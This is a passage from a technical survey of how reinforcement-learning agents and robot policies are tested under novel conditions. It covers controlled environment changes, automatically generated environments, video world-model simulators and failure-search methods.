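| Trees break only with an axe | 68,160 | 114,240 |
| Fences surround the trees | 66,400 | 701,760 |
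| Trader deals only from a distance | 96,480 | 350,880 |
| Crafting table is on fire | 252,000 | 127,200 |

Goel and colleagues write that the hybrids adapted faster to every change, but the last row shows that PPO alone needed about half as many steps as the hybrid to adapt to the burning table. If they had tested only fences, the hybrid would have appeared ten times faster.

The fifth change added a chest that held every ingredient for the pogo stick. The hybrids never learned to use it, because they start learning only when an action fails and their old plan still worked. The PPO agents did little better, saving about three steps per task.

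### Starting where another agent left off

The relay-race study by Lan and colleagues changed only the state in which an agent took control. If a robot is already toppling, no policy may be able to save it, so Lan and colleagues used only controllable states. These were states on a high-return run with enough steps left to show that some policy could continue from there.

The researchers trained ten agents with each of four methods for each of the four robots. Every agent produced 200 runs. The researchers kept the 100 with the highest returns and took five states from each run. An agent passed the test from a given state if it kept going for a fixed number of steps without falling.

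Some of the agents had trained with ATLA-PPO, a method that prepares them for disturbed observations. On the two-legged robot Walker2d, these agents failed in 75 to 89 percent of cases when started from states that other agents had reached. Ordinary PPO agents failed in 70 to 87 percent, so training for disturbed observations gave no protection against this different kind of change.

Because only the starting state had changed, a possible remedy was to train agents from more starting states. Lan and colleagues began some training episodes from states in the agent's own earlier runs, choosing those from which it now expected little reward. On Humanoid, SAC agents trained this way failed from about 6 percent of other SAC agents' states, down from 38 percent, and did no worse from the normal start. This is good evidence that the original agents failed because they had practised from too few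 starting states, rather than because the robot was too hard to balance from the new ones.

### A hidden rule on a binary tape

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) took the idea of a single controlled change further, with a world small enough to describe completely. The agent sees a tape of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, joined in a ring. It has 32 steps to turn the tape into a target pattern, such as all zeros.

Each step has two parts. First the agent chooses a cell and flips it. Then a hidden rule rewrites all 32 cells at once. A cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours after the flip:

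k = 4 × left + 2 × centre + right

new value = entry k of the rule's table

Three cells can form eight patterns, numbered 0 to 7, so a rule is a table of eight zeros and ones. There are 2⁸ = 256 such tables, called the elementary cellular automata. Rule 0 turns every cell to 0, Rule 204 leaves every cell unchanged, and Rule 30 produces irregular patterns in which one flipped cell can soon affect many others.

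To divide the rules into training and test sets, Pan ran each one briefly and recorded features such as the share of 1s and how many cells changed per step. Farthest-point sampling then selects rules that are spread across these features, starting with one rule and repeatedly adding the rule farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. At test time, the tape, actions and observations stay the same, and only the set of hidden rules differs.

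An early draft of the paper reported results for only five held-out tasks. The best method had a success rate of 0.307, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.60, which is too wide to rank the methods. In the later version, Pan trained each method 20 times with different random seeds, for 200,000 steps each time, and tested every agent on all rules in both sets.

Strict success means that the tape matches the target exactly. DQN achieved it in 7.3% of episodes with training rules and 4.8% with held-out rules, compared with 27.3% and 20.2% for an explicit belief-tracker. The belief-tracker keeps a list of possible rules and, after every step, removes those that would have produced a different tape.

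For comparison, Pan ran a planner that knows the true rule. It simulates a limited number of random flip sequences and follows the most promising one. Its success rate was 0.187. The belief-tracker beat it on both sets, so this is not the best possible score. In a smaller version, with 16 cells and 16 steps, the planner solved rule 30 only 10 percent of the time. An agent trained on that rule alone, with a method called PEARL, solved it 95 percent of the time.

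### Harder rules or unfamiliar ones

Pan attributes the drop mainly to the change of rules, but a new rule can be unfamiliar, harder, or both. Pan classifies 22 of the 30 held-out rules as chaotic, meaning that many cells change at each step and the tape stays disordered.

The planner helps to separate the two explanations because it knows every rule, so unfamiliarity cannot lower its score. In one episode on each held-out rule, it succeeded on one of the two stable rules, one of the six periodic rules and none of the 22 chaotic ones. That is 2 out of 30, or 0.067, well below its main score of 0.187, which comes from a larger evaluation. This is only weak evidence that the held-out rules are harder, because with 30 episodes the planner's true success rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 22 percent.

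Agents can also fail on chaotic rules they were trained on. Pan trained two variants of DQN on one rule at a time, and neither ever solved rule 30 or rule 110, both chaotic, on the 32-cell tape. Such an agent's failure on a held-out chaotic rule is therefore little evidence that unfamiliarity caused it.

A difference in the mix of rules could explain DQN's whole drop from 0.073 on the training rules to 0.048 on the held-out rules. Suppose DQN never succeeds with chaotic rules and succeeds 18 percent of the time with all others, familiar or not. Eight of the 30 held-out rules are not chaotic, so its held-out score would be 0.18 × 8/30 = 0.048. If 40.5 percent of the training rules were not chaotic, its training score would be 0.073. Pan does not report the mix of the training rules, so this explanation remains possible.

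The belief-tracker's lower score on the held-out rules also raises doubts. A random tape of 32 cells usually contains all eight patterns, so one step usually reveals the whole rule. If the tracker's list includes the held-out rules, it should identify them as quickly as the training rules. Its lower score would then have to come from what it does after identifying the rule, or from the held-out rules being harder to control.

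The intervals from the 20 seeds are narrow, only a few thousandths wide for some methods, but they describe how much the result varies between training runs on the same two sets of rules. They would be just as narrow if the test rules were simply harder, so they don't rule out that explanation.

Not all of the low scores come from hard rules. Rule 204 never changes a cell by itself, so an agent can always clear the tape by flipping the 1s one after another. Yet the two DQN variants, trained only on rule 204, never cleared a 32-cell tape. Some of these agents had learned too little for a test of generalisation to be very informative.

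A stronger version of the experiment would compare scores within each type of rule, or swap the two sets. If agents trained on the 30 held-out rules also scored about 0.048 on them, difficulty would explain DQN's drop. If they scored about 0.073, unfamiliarity would explain it better. The stronger version would also run the planner for the same time on both sets. DQN's held-out score is 26 percent of the planner's main score but 72 percent of the planner's held-out score, and Pan advises measuring the planner again whenever the mix of rules changes.

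### What the designer did not think of

Controlled changes are most useful for finding causes. A tester can repeat the same change, make it larger or smaller, and check whether a remedy works, as Lan and colleagues did with starting states. The main precaution, which TAPE illustrates, is to get separate evidence of how hard the new conditions are for an agent that knows them, because a change can make the task harder or easier even when the rest of the program stays the same.

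The drawback is that someone has to think of each change. NovGrid, NovelGridworlds and NovelGym each come with only 11 or 12 ready-made changes. Developers who know the list can prepare an agent for everything on it, and its score will then be a poor measure of how it handles other changes. The lists also consist mostly of single changes. A delivery robot that moves to a new building may encounter a slippery floor, dim light and a different type of door at once. An agent that copes with each separately can still fail when they occur together.

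## Generating novel environments automatically

A program can produce changes that nobody thought of in advance if it edits the rules of an environment instead of picking from a list. The rules must then be in a form that a program can edit, such as the lists of actions and events, with their preconditions and effects, that planners work from. A common language for these lists is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In the key room, one rule could be:

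- action: open the door
- preconditions: the agent is next to the door, and it holds the yellow key
- effect: the door is open

A transformation is an edit to these rules. Deleting the precondition about the yellow key makes a room whose door needs no key. Making the blue key work instead requires deleting that precondition and adding one for the blue key. Molineaux and colleagues give an example for CartPole, in which an added effect makes each push use up some of a resource. That edit does nothing unless a second one gives running out a consequence, for instance by blocking further pushes.

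### Three filters for random edits

In *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues (2022) describe a generator that randomly makes such edits to environments written in PDDL, although its rule language cannot yet express all of them. The generator has 24 types of edit, such as adding an effect to an action or removing an event. For Data Network, a problem from a 2018 planning competition, they calculate that a single edit can produce at least 1,570,323 different environments. Two successive edits would give about 2.5 trillion combinations, too many to list, so the generator is meant to sample them.

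Many random edits would make poor tests because an agent could not learn anything from them, so the design keeps only edits that pass three filters. Let E be the original environment, E′ the changed one, and V(π, E) the expected performance of policy π in E.

- Relevant: the change affects performance. For some policy π, V(π, E′) ≠ V(π, E).
- Noticeable: the change affects what the agent observes. Under some policy, a certain set of histories almost always occurs in E′ and almost never in E.
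- Controllable: the agent can do something about the change. For some policy π′, V(π′, E′) > V(π\*, E′), where π\* is the best policy for E.

(The paper's formula for controllability has ≥ where its text requires an improvement. With ≥, every change would pass, because π′ could be π\* itself.)

The key room can illustrate all three. Suppose an agent that reaches the goal earns points, minus a few for the electricity it used, which it cannot sense. An agent that never reaches the goal scores zero, however much electricity it used.

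| Edit | Relevant | Noticeable | Controllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blue key works instead of the yellow one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The yellow key vanishes once the door is open | No | Yes | No |
| Crossing one patch of floor uses ten times the electricity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nothing can open the door | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent could save electricity by walking around the patch, but it has no way to learn this. A level with a door that never opens is impossible, so every policy fails equally on it.

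Making the key vanish is technically a relevant edit, because a policy that gave up whenever its key vanished would score differently in the two rooms. The definition of noticeability is just as broad. A door that no longer needs a key passes all three filters because some policy would walk straight to the door and discover the change, even though an agent that always fetches the yellow key first never would.

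### What passed

Dannenhauer and colleagues tested only the relevance filter. They assumed noticeability because the agent can observe everything in Data Network, and they left controllability for later work. They listed 136 edits rather than sampling from the 1.57 million environments. Each edit added one effect to an existing action or event and was compatible with the objects already involved in it.

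For each edit, the researchers made ten problems in which the changed action or event could happen from the start. A planner made one plan from the old rules and one from the new rules, and a simulator ran both under the new rules. If the two plans' costs differed in any of the ten problems, they counted the edit as relevant. They then repeated the comparison on the competition's own problems.

All 136 edits passed the filter, but this is weak evidence that it works, since it had nothing to reject. The average cost under the original rules was 647. Many edits had only a small effect. A good number made the problems easier, a few made them trivial, and only a few made them slightly harder. A tester who wants demanding changes would also need to set a minimum size of effect.

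The check also differs from the definition of relevance because it compares two plans in one environment, whereas the definition compares one policy in two environments. An edit that doubled the cost of every action would affect performance, but the check would reject it because the two plans would be the same. When the plan made from the new rules has a lower cost, knowing about the change helps, which is close to what controllability requires. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of controllability than the paper suggests, at least for the edits that made problems easier.

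### From an edited rule to a running game

*Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer, 2023) used the generator to test trained agents in Monopoly and in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The generator produces edited rule files, but no simulator can run them, so a person looks through about 100 files, picks a promising change, and programs it into the real game. This takes two to four hours per novelty, not counting the initial work of writing the game's rules.

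Some of the changes had large effects. The Monopoly agent originally won 69 percent of its games against three programmed opponents, but it won fewer than one in 1,000 when players owed rent only if the property's owner was in jail. The VizDoom agent originally won 99.1 percent of its games, but it won none when each rotation turned the player a further 15 degrees to the left.

Bercasio and colleagues did not check whether any other policy could win, so these results don't show that the agents could have adapted better. Under the jail rule, players rarely owe rent, so few may go bankrupt and many games may end without a winner. The agent's win rate would then fall no matter how well it played. The opponents' win rates under the new rule would help show whether this happened.

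### Environments that language models write as code

A language model can write an environment directly as a program, so nobody has to translate a rule file. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) first give a model descriptions of earlier tasks, including some the agent failed to learn, and ask for a new and interesting one. They then use a second prompt to turn the new description into code for the physics simulator PyBullet. The code sets up the scene, updates it at each step, calculates the reward and determines when the episode ends.

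*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) applies a similar method, DiCode, to the survival game Craftax. The model's prompt contains an earlier level and the agent's success rates on that level and in the full game. The model can change the map, the agent's starting equipment, and rules such as how much damage a blow does. For example, after the agent had done well on a level with ready-made workstations and plentiful resources, the model wrote a version without them.

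In *PlayTrain*, by Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026), a model needs only a short description of a game, or of a change to one, to write a single JavaScript file that both people and agents can play. One variant of Breakout has smaller bricks and three balls in play at once. A variant of Frostbite moves the game from the Arctic to a jungle but keeps the same rules, so only the agent's observations change. Truong and colleagues trained agents on the originals and on the variants. The agents learned some of the variants, but the results don't show how an agent trained on an original game performs on its variant.

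*AutoEnv* (2025) reports generating environments automatically at an average cost of $4.12 each. It treats transitions, observations and rewards as separate components, which could help a tester change one at a time.

### Catching broken and impossible environments

The simplest check of a generated environment is to run its code. About 60 percent of DiCode's programs compile and complete a short run, and the system discards the rest. OMNI-EPIC returns error messages to the model and allows it up to five attempts to fix the code. PlayTrain plays the same random actions in two copies of a game and requires identical observations from both. None of these checks tests whether a task can be completed, so a maze with no exit would pass them all.

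A person or an agent has to solve a level to show that it is solvable. *Octax* (2025) trained agents on games that a language model had written at three levels of difficulty, and the agents reached returns of 10, 9 and 8. In *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), people played each generated game and told the model what to fix. A finished game took an average of 4.7 rounds of feedback and about half an hour. OMNI-EPIC uses a success check that the model writes for each task. The check's results matched human judgments 72.7 percent of the time, so a tester could not rely on it alone.

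Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a longer series of filters in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*. OpenAI's model o1 wrote 1,000 two-player games, and 126 passed every filter. The first filters removed games that needed too much computation, crashed, or lasted more than 100 moves. Verma and colleagues then trained agents on each remaining game by self-play, saved four versions from different stages of training, and matched every version against every other. They kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80 percent of the time, which showed that the losing version could be beaten. They used that losing version as the opponent in the final test.

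That proof is weaker than it sounds if each pair met only six times, as the description suggests. Two equally strong players would finish 5–1 or 6–0 about 22 percent of the time. Four versions make six pairs, so at least one pair would reach that score by luck in about 77 percent of games. More matches between the chosen pair would fix this with little extra computation. The code seems sound, since the researchers read and played ten of the 126 games and all ten followed their descriptions.

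Filters also change the mix of environments. Combat games made up 31.1 percent of the original 1,000 but only 9.4 percent of those that passed, while games about numbers rose from 20.3 to 36.7 percent. Verma and colleagues suspect that combat games are harder to implement correctly. About one in 25 combat games passed, compared with nearly one in four number games, so an average score over the remaining games mostly reflects the kinds that are easy to program.

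### Measuring diversity

Faldor and colleagues measure the diversity of tasks by converting each task's description and code into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. They reduce each list to a point on a flat map, divide the map into squares, and count how many squares contain a task. OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more squares than versions that lacked either the archive of past tasks or the request for interesting ones.

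Verma and colleagues checked the games' code with a plagiarism detector, which scores the similarity of each pair of programs from 0 to 1. The median game scored 0.41 against its closest match, compared with 0.72 for known plagiarism in the detector's example data.

Both methods compare the text of the environments rather than what an agent has to do in them. For example, moving Frostbite to the jungle changes much of the code that draws the game but none of the strategy, whereas reversing one inequality changes a single character and might require the opposite strategy. A tester could instead take an agent that plays one environment well and measure how badly it does in the next.

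### Testing instead of training

OMNI-EPIC and DiCode generate levels for training, and a good training level can be a bad test level. DiCode favours levels with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This is highest when p is 0.5 and zero when the agent always or never succeeds. The agent's average success rate on its training levels accordingly stayed near 0.5, even as it got better at the full game. If testers chose levels this way for each agent, weak and strong agents would all score about 0.5. A fair comparison needs the same levels for every agent. (Generators that deliberately look for an agent's shortfall serve a different purpose.)

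Mitsides and colleagues also tried leaving the earlier level and the agent's record out of the prompt. Agents trained on the resulting levels reached a mean return of 41.1 in the full game, about the same as the 41.6 from ordinary training and well below the 48.6 from full DiCode. Testing, though, requires levels that don't depend on any agent's record.

An impossible level wastes some computing time during training, but in a test it counts as a failure by the agent. Unfamiliar goals can also distort a test. Each DiCode level has its own goal, which the policy receives as an input. An agent without that input would keep pursuing its old goal and seem to lack the skill being tested.

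Testers also have to keep their levels out of the agent's training, so Ying and colleagues publish only 10 percent of their games. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, a program that sets research problems for AI agents and creates the hidden test part of each problem only after the agent has finished its work.

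### Surprises or recombinations

DiscoGen can produce about 100 billion tasks, but a large number of tasks is weak evidence that any of them will be surprising. For a research field with m replaceable parts of an algorithm, d datasets and b software variants, the number is

N = 6b × (2^m − 1) × (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

The 6 comes from three ways of scoring and two ways of starting. With six parts, six datasets and one variant, N is already 227,556. For an agent that has worked with every part and every dataset, new tasks would only be new selections of them. The generator could also produce the fixed set of test tasks that Goldie and colleagues provide.

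The rule-editing generator has a similar limit. In the experiment with 136 edits, every added effect used facts that Data Network's rules already contained. The generator can invent a new type of object, but the type has no effect until further edits connect it to an action or event. Recombinations can still surprise people. For example, few designers would think to list a rule that makes rent depend on whether the owner is in jail.

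Language models can generate a wider range of environments. OMNI-EPIC started from three example tasks without moving objects and produced moving platforms, buttons and levers, but it still relied on PyBullet for the physics. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that DiCode cannot invent entirely new mechanics because Craftax's engine is fixed. PlayTrain is less constrained because each game's file contains its own rules, but its games are mostly two-dimensional and only a few hundred lines long. Faldor and colleagues found no copies of their environments online, but they cannot rule out that their environments resemble some in the language model's training data. This would matter little for an agent trained from scratch, because it never saw that data.

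The evidence so far therefore suggests that these methods recombine existing parts, and that a language model writing the code has many more parts to draw on. Recombination can still be useful for testing, because a situation only has to be new to the agent. Goel and colleagues note that flipping a room's layout is new to an agent that assumes a fixed map, but may not be to one that navigates with laser sensors. The switch to the blue key was a simple recombination, but it reduced a trained agent almost to the level of random play.

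When developers train agents on a generator's output, everything the generator commonly produces becomes in-distribution, so fresh samples mainly test for memorisation. To avoid this, a tester can keep whole types of edit out of training, such as every edit that adds an event, or use a second generator that the developers have not seen.

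## Testing robot policies in generated video

Most of the tests so far ran in simulators or games, where a program can reset the world at once and a failure breaks nothing. With a physical robot, somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt, watch the arm and record the result. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of the robot policy OpenVLA that took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. Nobody can restore a physical scene to exactly the same starting state each time. Some tests would also be dangerous, such as putting a person's hand in front of a robot to see whether the robot avoids it.

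A physics simulator removes the danger, but someone has to build each object in it, and physics engines struggle with soft objects (Mei, Yin and colleagues, *Robotic Video World Models*, 2026). Several groups have therefore started to run robot policies inside a world model, a learned model that predicts what happens next from the current situation and an action. The world models in this section generate video, so the policy receives images that its cameras might have recorded.

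### From one photograph to a complete trial

Google DeepMind described such a system in December 2025. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, started from Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, and trained it further on recordings of robots. Their robot, ALOHA 2, has two arms and four cameras: one overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist. The policies learned from human demonstrations instead of rewards, but this makes little difference to how the test works:

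1. An image-editing model changes an overhead photograph of an ordinary scene to match a written description, for example by adding a pink brush. The testers change the robot's instruction too, so that it has to put the brush in a bowl instead of a banana.
2. A version of Veo 2 fills in what the other three cameras would show.
3. The policy receives the four images and the instruction, and outputs the robot's movements for the next second.
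4. The video model takes the current images and the commanded poses of the robot, and generates the next frames for all four cameras. The policy receives these frames, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the video is eight seconds long.
5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

Choromanski and colleagues tested four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as a new background, a small plush toy as a distractor, a large one, and a new object for the robot to handle. An earlier method also used edited photographs, but it predicted failures from how abnormal the first images looked. Running the whole episode also captures mistakes that develop later, as the policy's own actions change what it sees.

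### Comparison with real trials

The researchers checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of eight saved versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks. In the first test, which used 80 combinations of ordinary scenes and instructions, the video model ranked the eight versions accurately. The researchers then rebuilt the edited scenes with real cloths, toys and objects, and ran five of the versions in them.

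They scored predicted rankings with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i, and n the number of policies.

V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the prediction puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0

MMRV = (1/n) × the sum over i of the largest V(i, j)

Here are three invented policies and two invented simulators:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
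|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Z | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Simulator 1 gets only X and Y, whose real rates differ by 0.20, in the wrong order. The largest violation is 0.20 for X, 0.20 for Y and 0 for Z, so the MMRV is 0.40/3, or about 0.13. Simulator 2 reverses the whole order, so the largest violations are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.50, and the MMRV is about 0.43.

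A perfect ranking scores 0, even if every predicted rate is half the real one. A high correlation doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Simulator 1's predictions have a correlation of 0.87 with the real rates, but a tester who relied on them would choose Y over the better policy, X.

The same measure can rank conditions instead of policies. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the video model predicted that distractors would do the least harm, a new background more, and a new object the most. This ranking was close to the one from real trials but not a perfect match, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. An MMRV of exactly 0.06 would result from swapping two of the four conditions if their real success rates differed by 12 percentage points. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because four pairs of unrelated random numbers have a correlation of 0.86 or more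 about 7 percent of the time.

In the videos, when the instruction named an unfamiliar object, the policy often moved toward a familiar one, such as the banana instead of the brush. This may explain why new objects were so hard. A developer could respond by collecting more training data with varied objects.

Choromanski and colleagues compared the five policies under each kind of change and found that the predictions were most accurate for backgrounds and distractors. All the policies did badly with new objects, so there was little difference between them for the simulator to detect. To rank policies on new objects, a tester would need to include objects that at least one policy can handle.

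The predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones, in both ordinary and changed scenes. These predictions can help a tester compare policies or conditions, but not estimate how often a robot will succeed. Errors in the video may partly explain the gap. The model has trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects, and in one clip an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. If such an error spoils an attempt, the person judging it may record a failure that the policy didn't cause.

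Choromanski and colleagues list three further limits. Their episodes last eight seconds, but many robot tasks would need a minute or more of consistent video. People still have to score the results, and video generation must become more efficient.

### Scenes too dangerous to stage

The same system can place a robot in a hazardous scene without risk to anyone. Choromanski and colleagues generated pairs of an image and a request, and used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter them. Each pair had to contain a hazard that could be recognised only from the image and the request together. It also had to either leave something unclear, such as which bottle to pick up or where to put it down, or include a person in the robot's workspace.

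The researchers left out plainly unsafe requests, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a separate filter could refuse them without running the policy. In the remaining scenes, the danger depends on what the robot does.

In one video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop on a pair of scissors, which could break the screen. The researchers restaged these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

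This is good evidence that generated video can reveal real hazards. But the paper reports examples rather than rates, so it's unclear how many hazards the system misses or how many of its warnings are false. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* that a generator can show a rare event without giving it a reliable probability. For example, the video of the red block shows that the robot can touch a hand, but not how often it would.

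### Automatic scoring with RoboWorld

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human judges with GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images. It scores each video from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. A completed task gets 5, and an approach without contact gets 2. If the video itself breaks down, for example because the object vanishes, the policy gets 4, 3 or 1 depending on how far it had got. The judge uses the two fixed cameras to assess progress and the wrist camera only to spot errors in the video.

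RoboWorld evaluated eight policies from RoboArena, a benchmark whose leaderboard is based on real trials. It generated 4,186 videos from the first images of those trials in about 100 hours on one graphics processor. Its scores correlated with the leaderboard at 0.989. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.970, but it fell to 0.922 when the judge recorded only success or failure, and to 0.862 when the judge could also use the wrist camera to assess success. Partial credit therefore seems to help, although it cannot show whether a policy would have finished the task if the video had not broken down.

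Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like eight extreme places, including a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a disaster site. The scores' correlation with the leaderboard fell only slightly, from 0.989 to 0.970. They take this as a sign that RoboWorld could test policies before they are deployed in such places. This is weak evidence, because they compared the scores with the ordinary leaderboard, not with real trials in a mine or a spacecraft. If dust and darkness in a real mine changed which policy was best, an accurate simulator's scores would correlate less with the ordinary leaderboard.

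### A consistency check in SC3-Eval

Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *SC3-Eval*, added a way to notice when a generated video has gone wrong. Their model can predict frames from actions, and it can also work backwards and estimate the actions from the frames. After each short stretch of video, the program compares the two:

U = (1/l) × the sum over i of ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖

Here aᵢ is an action the policy commanded, âᵢ is the action estimated from the generated frames, and l is the number of actions in the stretch. Suppose the policy commands the arm to move five centimetres to the left, but the arm barely moves in the video. U is then large, and if it exceeds a set threshold, the program ends the run before the error grows.

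SC3-Eval's predictions for seven table-clearing policies had a correlation of 0.929 with real results and an MMRV of 0.119. Without the early stop, these worsened to 0.871 and 0.151. The check probably catches errors in the arm's movement better than errors in how objects behave. For example, U could stay small if the arm follows its commands exactly but a cup passes through the gripper.

SC3-Eval is also slow, taking 2.3 seconds on a powerful processor to generate the video for each 1.6 seconds of robot movement. Tseng and colleagues tested it only on episodes of up to about 20 seconds.

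### When the change is new to the simulator too

A video model also learns from data, so a scene that is unfamiliar to the policy may be unfamiliar to the simulator too. Its predictions could then be least reliable in the conditions being tested. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that a simulator that ranks familiar policies well may misrank one that visits new situations.

Tseng and colleagues tested this with a reversed task. SC3-Eval had trained on video of robots putting utensils in a bin and rubbish in a trash can. The reversed task swapped the two destinations but kept the same room and objects. The table gives the correlation with real results, followed by the MMRV.

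| How the video was generated | Familiar task | Reversed task |
|---|---|---|
| From the real robot's recorded actions | 0.959; 0.018 | 0.962; 0.022 |
| With the policy acting on the generated images | 0.984; 0.022 | 0.870; 0.171 |

The video model depicted the reversed task well when given actions from a real run. Its rankings became much worse only when the policy responded to generated images, which is how a tester would normally use the model. Tseng and colleagues attribute the decline to the video model operating outside its training distribution. SC3-Eval also lost most of its advantage on the reversed task, where an older model, Cosmos-Predict 2.5, had a correlation of 0.871.

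Even a correlation of 0.870 overstates how well the simulator can tell policies apart. Tseng and colleagues pooled measures of whether each policy followed the instruction, lifted the objects and placed them correctly. For every policy, placing the objects is much harder than following the instruction. Given the real success rates they report, predicting the average for each measure would produce a correlation of 0.74, even though all three policies would get identical scores.

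Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, studied small changes to a scene that make a policy fail. Using a physics simulator as the reference, they found 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes between which a policy's success rate differed sharply. They then ran the same policies in seven world models. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the difference in success rate was smaller in the world model than in the simulator.

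In one case, a policy's success rate fell from 100 percent to 0 when a bottle was rotated another 20 degrees. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues chose pairs for their large differences, so even random guesses would often understate those differences. The errors in direction are stronger evidence. For changes to an object's orientation, six of the seven models got the direction right less than half the time, whereas a second run of the physics simulator agreed with the first 95 percent of the time.

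### Simulators that expect success

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines optimism bias as a world model's tendency to show success after actions that should fail, such as releasing an object too early. It found this bias across the 12 model configurations it tested. One cause may be that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. *DreamTrue* (2026) found the same bias in its comparison models, which often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. It therefore trained its own model on the results of altered actions, which reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

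Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried a similar remedy on existing models. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, ran the altered actions to see which failed, and trained the models further on the results. In one set of simulated tasks, the share of failures that a model rated as likely successes fell from 80 percent to between 30 and 43 percent. On a real robot arm, the share of failures for which the predicted images looked more like success fell from 90 to 33 percent.

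After retraining, one model wrongly predicted failure for 38 percent of successful attempts in the same simulated tasks, up from 31 percent. On another set of tasks, LIBERO-10, it still could not tell failures from successes better than chance.

The Veo system predicted too little success, while these models tend to predict too much, so a tester can't apply one standard correction to every simulator. The safest approach is to run some real trials under each important kind of change and measure the simulator's error there, since it may be less accurate than in ordinary scenes.

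## Searching for the conditions in which an agent fails

A generator can produce millions of test levels, but a well-trained agent passes nearly all of them, and these passes reveal little about where it fails. Failure search focuses testing on levels that a particular agent is likely to fail. The same tools can help estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use when failures are too rare to count.

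### The cost of random testing

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested agents on two simulated tasks, driving a car without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid robot from falling. A level is a track shape in the driving task and the robot's starting pose in the humanoid task. The median humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes.

If an agent fails with probability r, the chance that N random tests all pass is

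P(no failure) = (1 − r)^N

For r = 1/110,000, a tester needs about 330,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. That is more than the roughly 275,000 episodes the agent trained for. A tester who stopped after 10,000 episodes would have a 91 percent chance of seeing no failure.

As a rule of thumb, if an agent fails each test with probability r, a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure takes about 3/r tests. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of good driving. To be 95 percent confident that its car crashes less often than once in 100 million miles, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash.

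Random testing also makes it hard to choose between good agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 saved versions of the humanoid agent, and 36 of them never failed in the random tests. Picking the last version would not have solved the problem, because reliability rose and fell during training.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The final agent rarely fails, but earlier versions failed more often, and the training log records where. Uesato and colleagues used this log to train a failure predictor, a model that estimates how likely the agent is to fail a level before anyone runs the test. Their method has five steps:

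1. During training, record each level, how far training had progressed, how much random noise was in the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. Discard the earliest episodes, in which the agent fails almost everywhere.
2. Train a neural network to predict failure from the level, the stage of training and the amount of noise.
3. Set the stage and the noise to the values for the final agent. The network now gives a predicted failure probability f(x) for any level x.
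4. Draw many random levels (1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid) and run the agent only on the one with the highest f(x).
5. Repeat with newly drawn levels until the agent fails.

Training the predictor on the final agent alone would take far too long. Collecting just 100 failures of the humanoid agent would require about 11 million episodes.

The method assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the failure probability is a product:

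f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here g(x) is the difficulty of the level and h(θ) is the weakness of version θ. A version that fails 100 times as often provides examples of difficult levels 100 times as fast. The predictor's estimate of h for the final agent may be badly wrong, but this error multiplies every prediction by the same number, so it doesn't change which level looks worst.

Drawing new levels each time also protects against the predictor being wrong about a single level. If the tester always ran the level with the highest prediction and that prediction was wrong, every test would be wasted.

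The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure. Each figure is the median over five agents, so the gains differ slightly from the ratios of the other columns.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The gains in time were smaller because the predictor took 5 minutes to train for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including training time, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. On a physical robot, where each episode is slow and needs supervision, the saving in episodes would matter more.

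A simpler approach is to replay the levels that the agent failed during training. For the humanoid, finding a failure this way took a median of about 10,000 episodes, but one of the five agents had learned to handle every level it had once failed, so replay could not find its remaining failures.

### Estimating how often the agent fails

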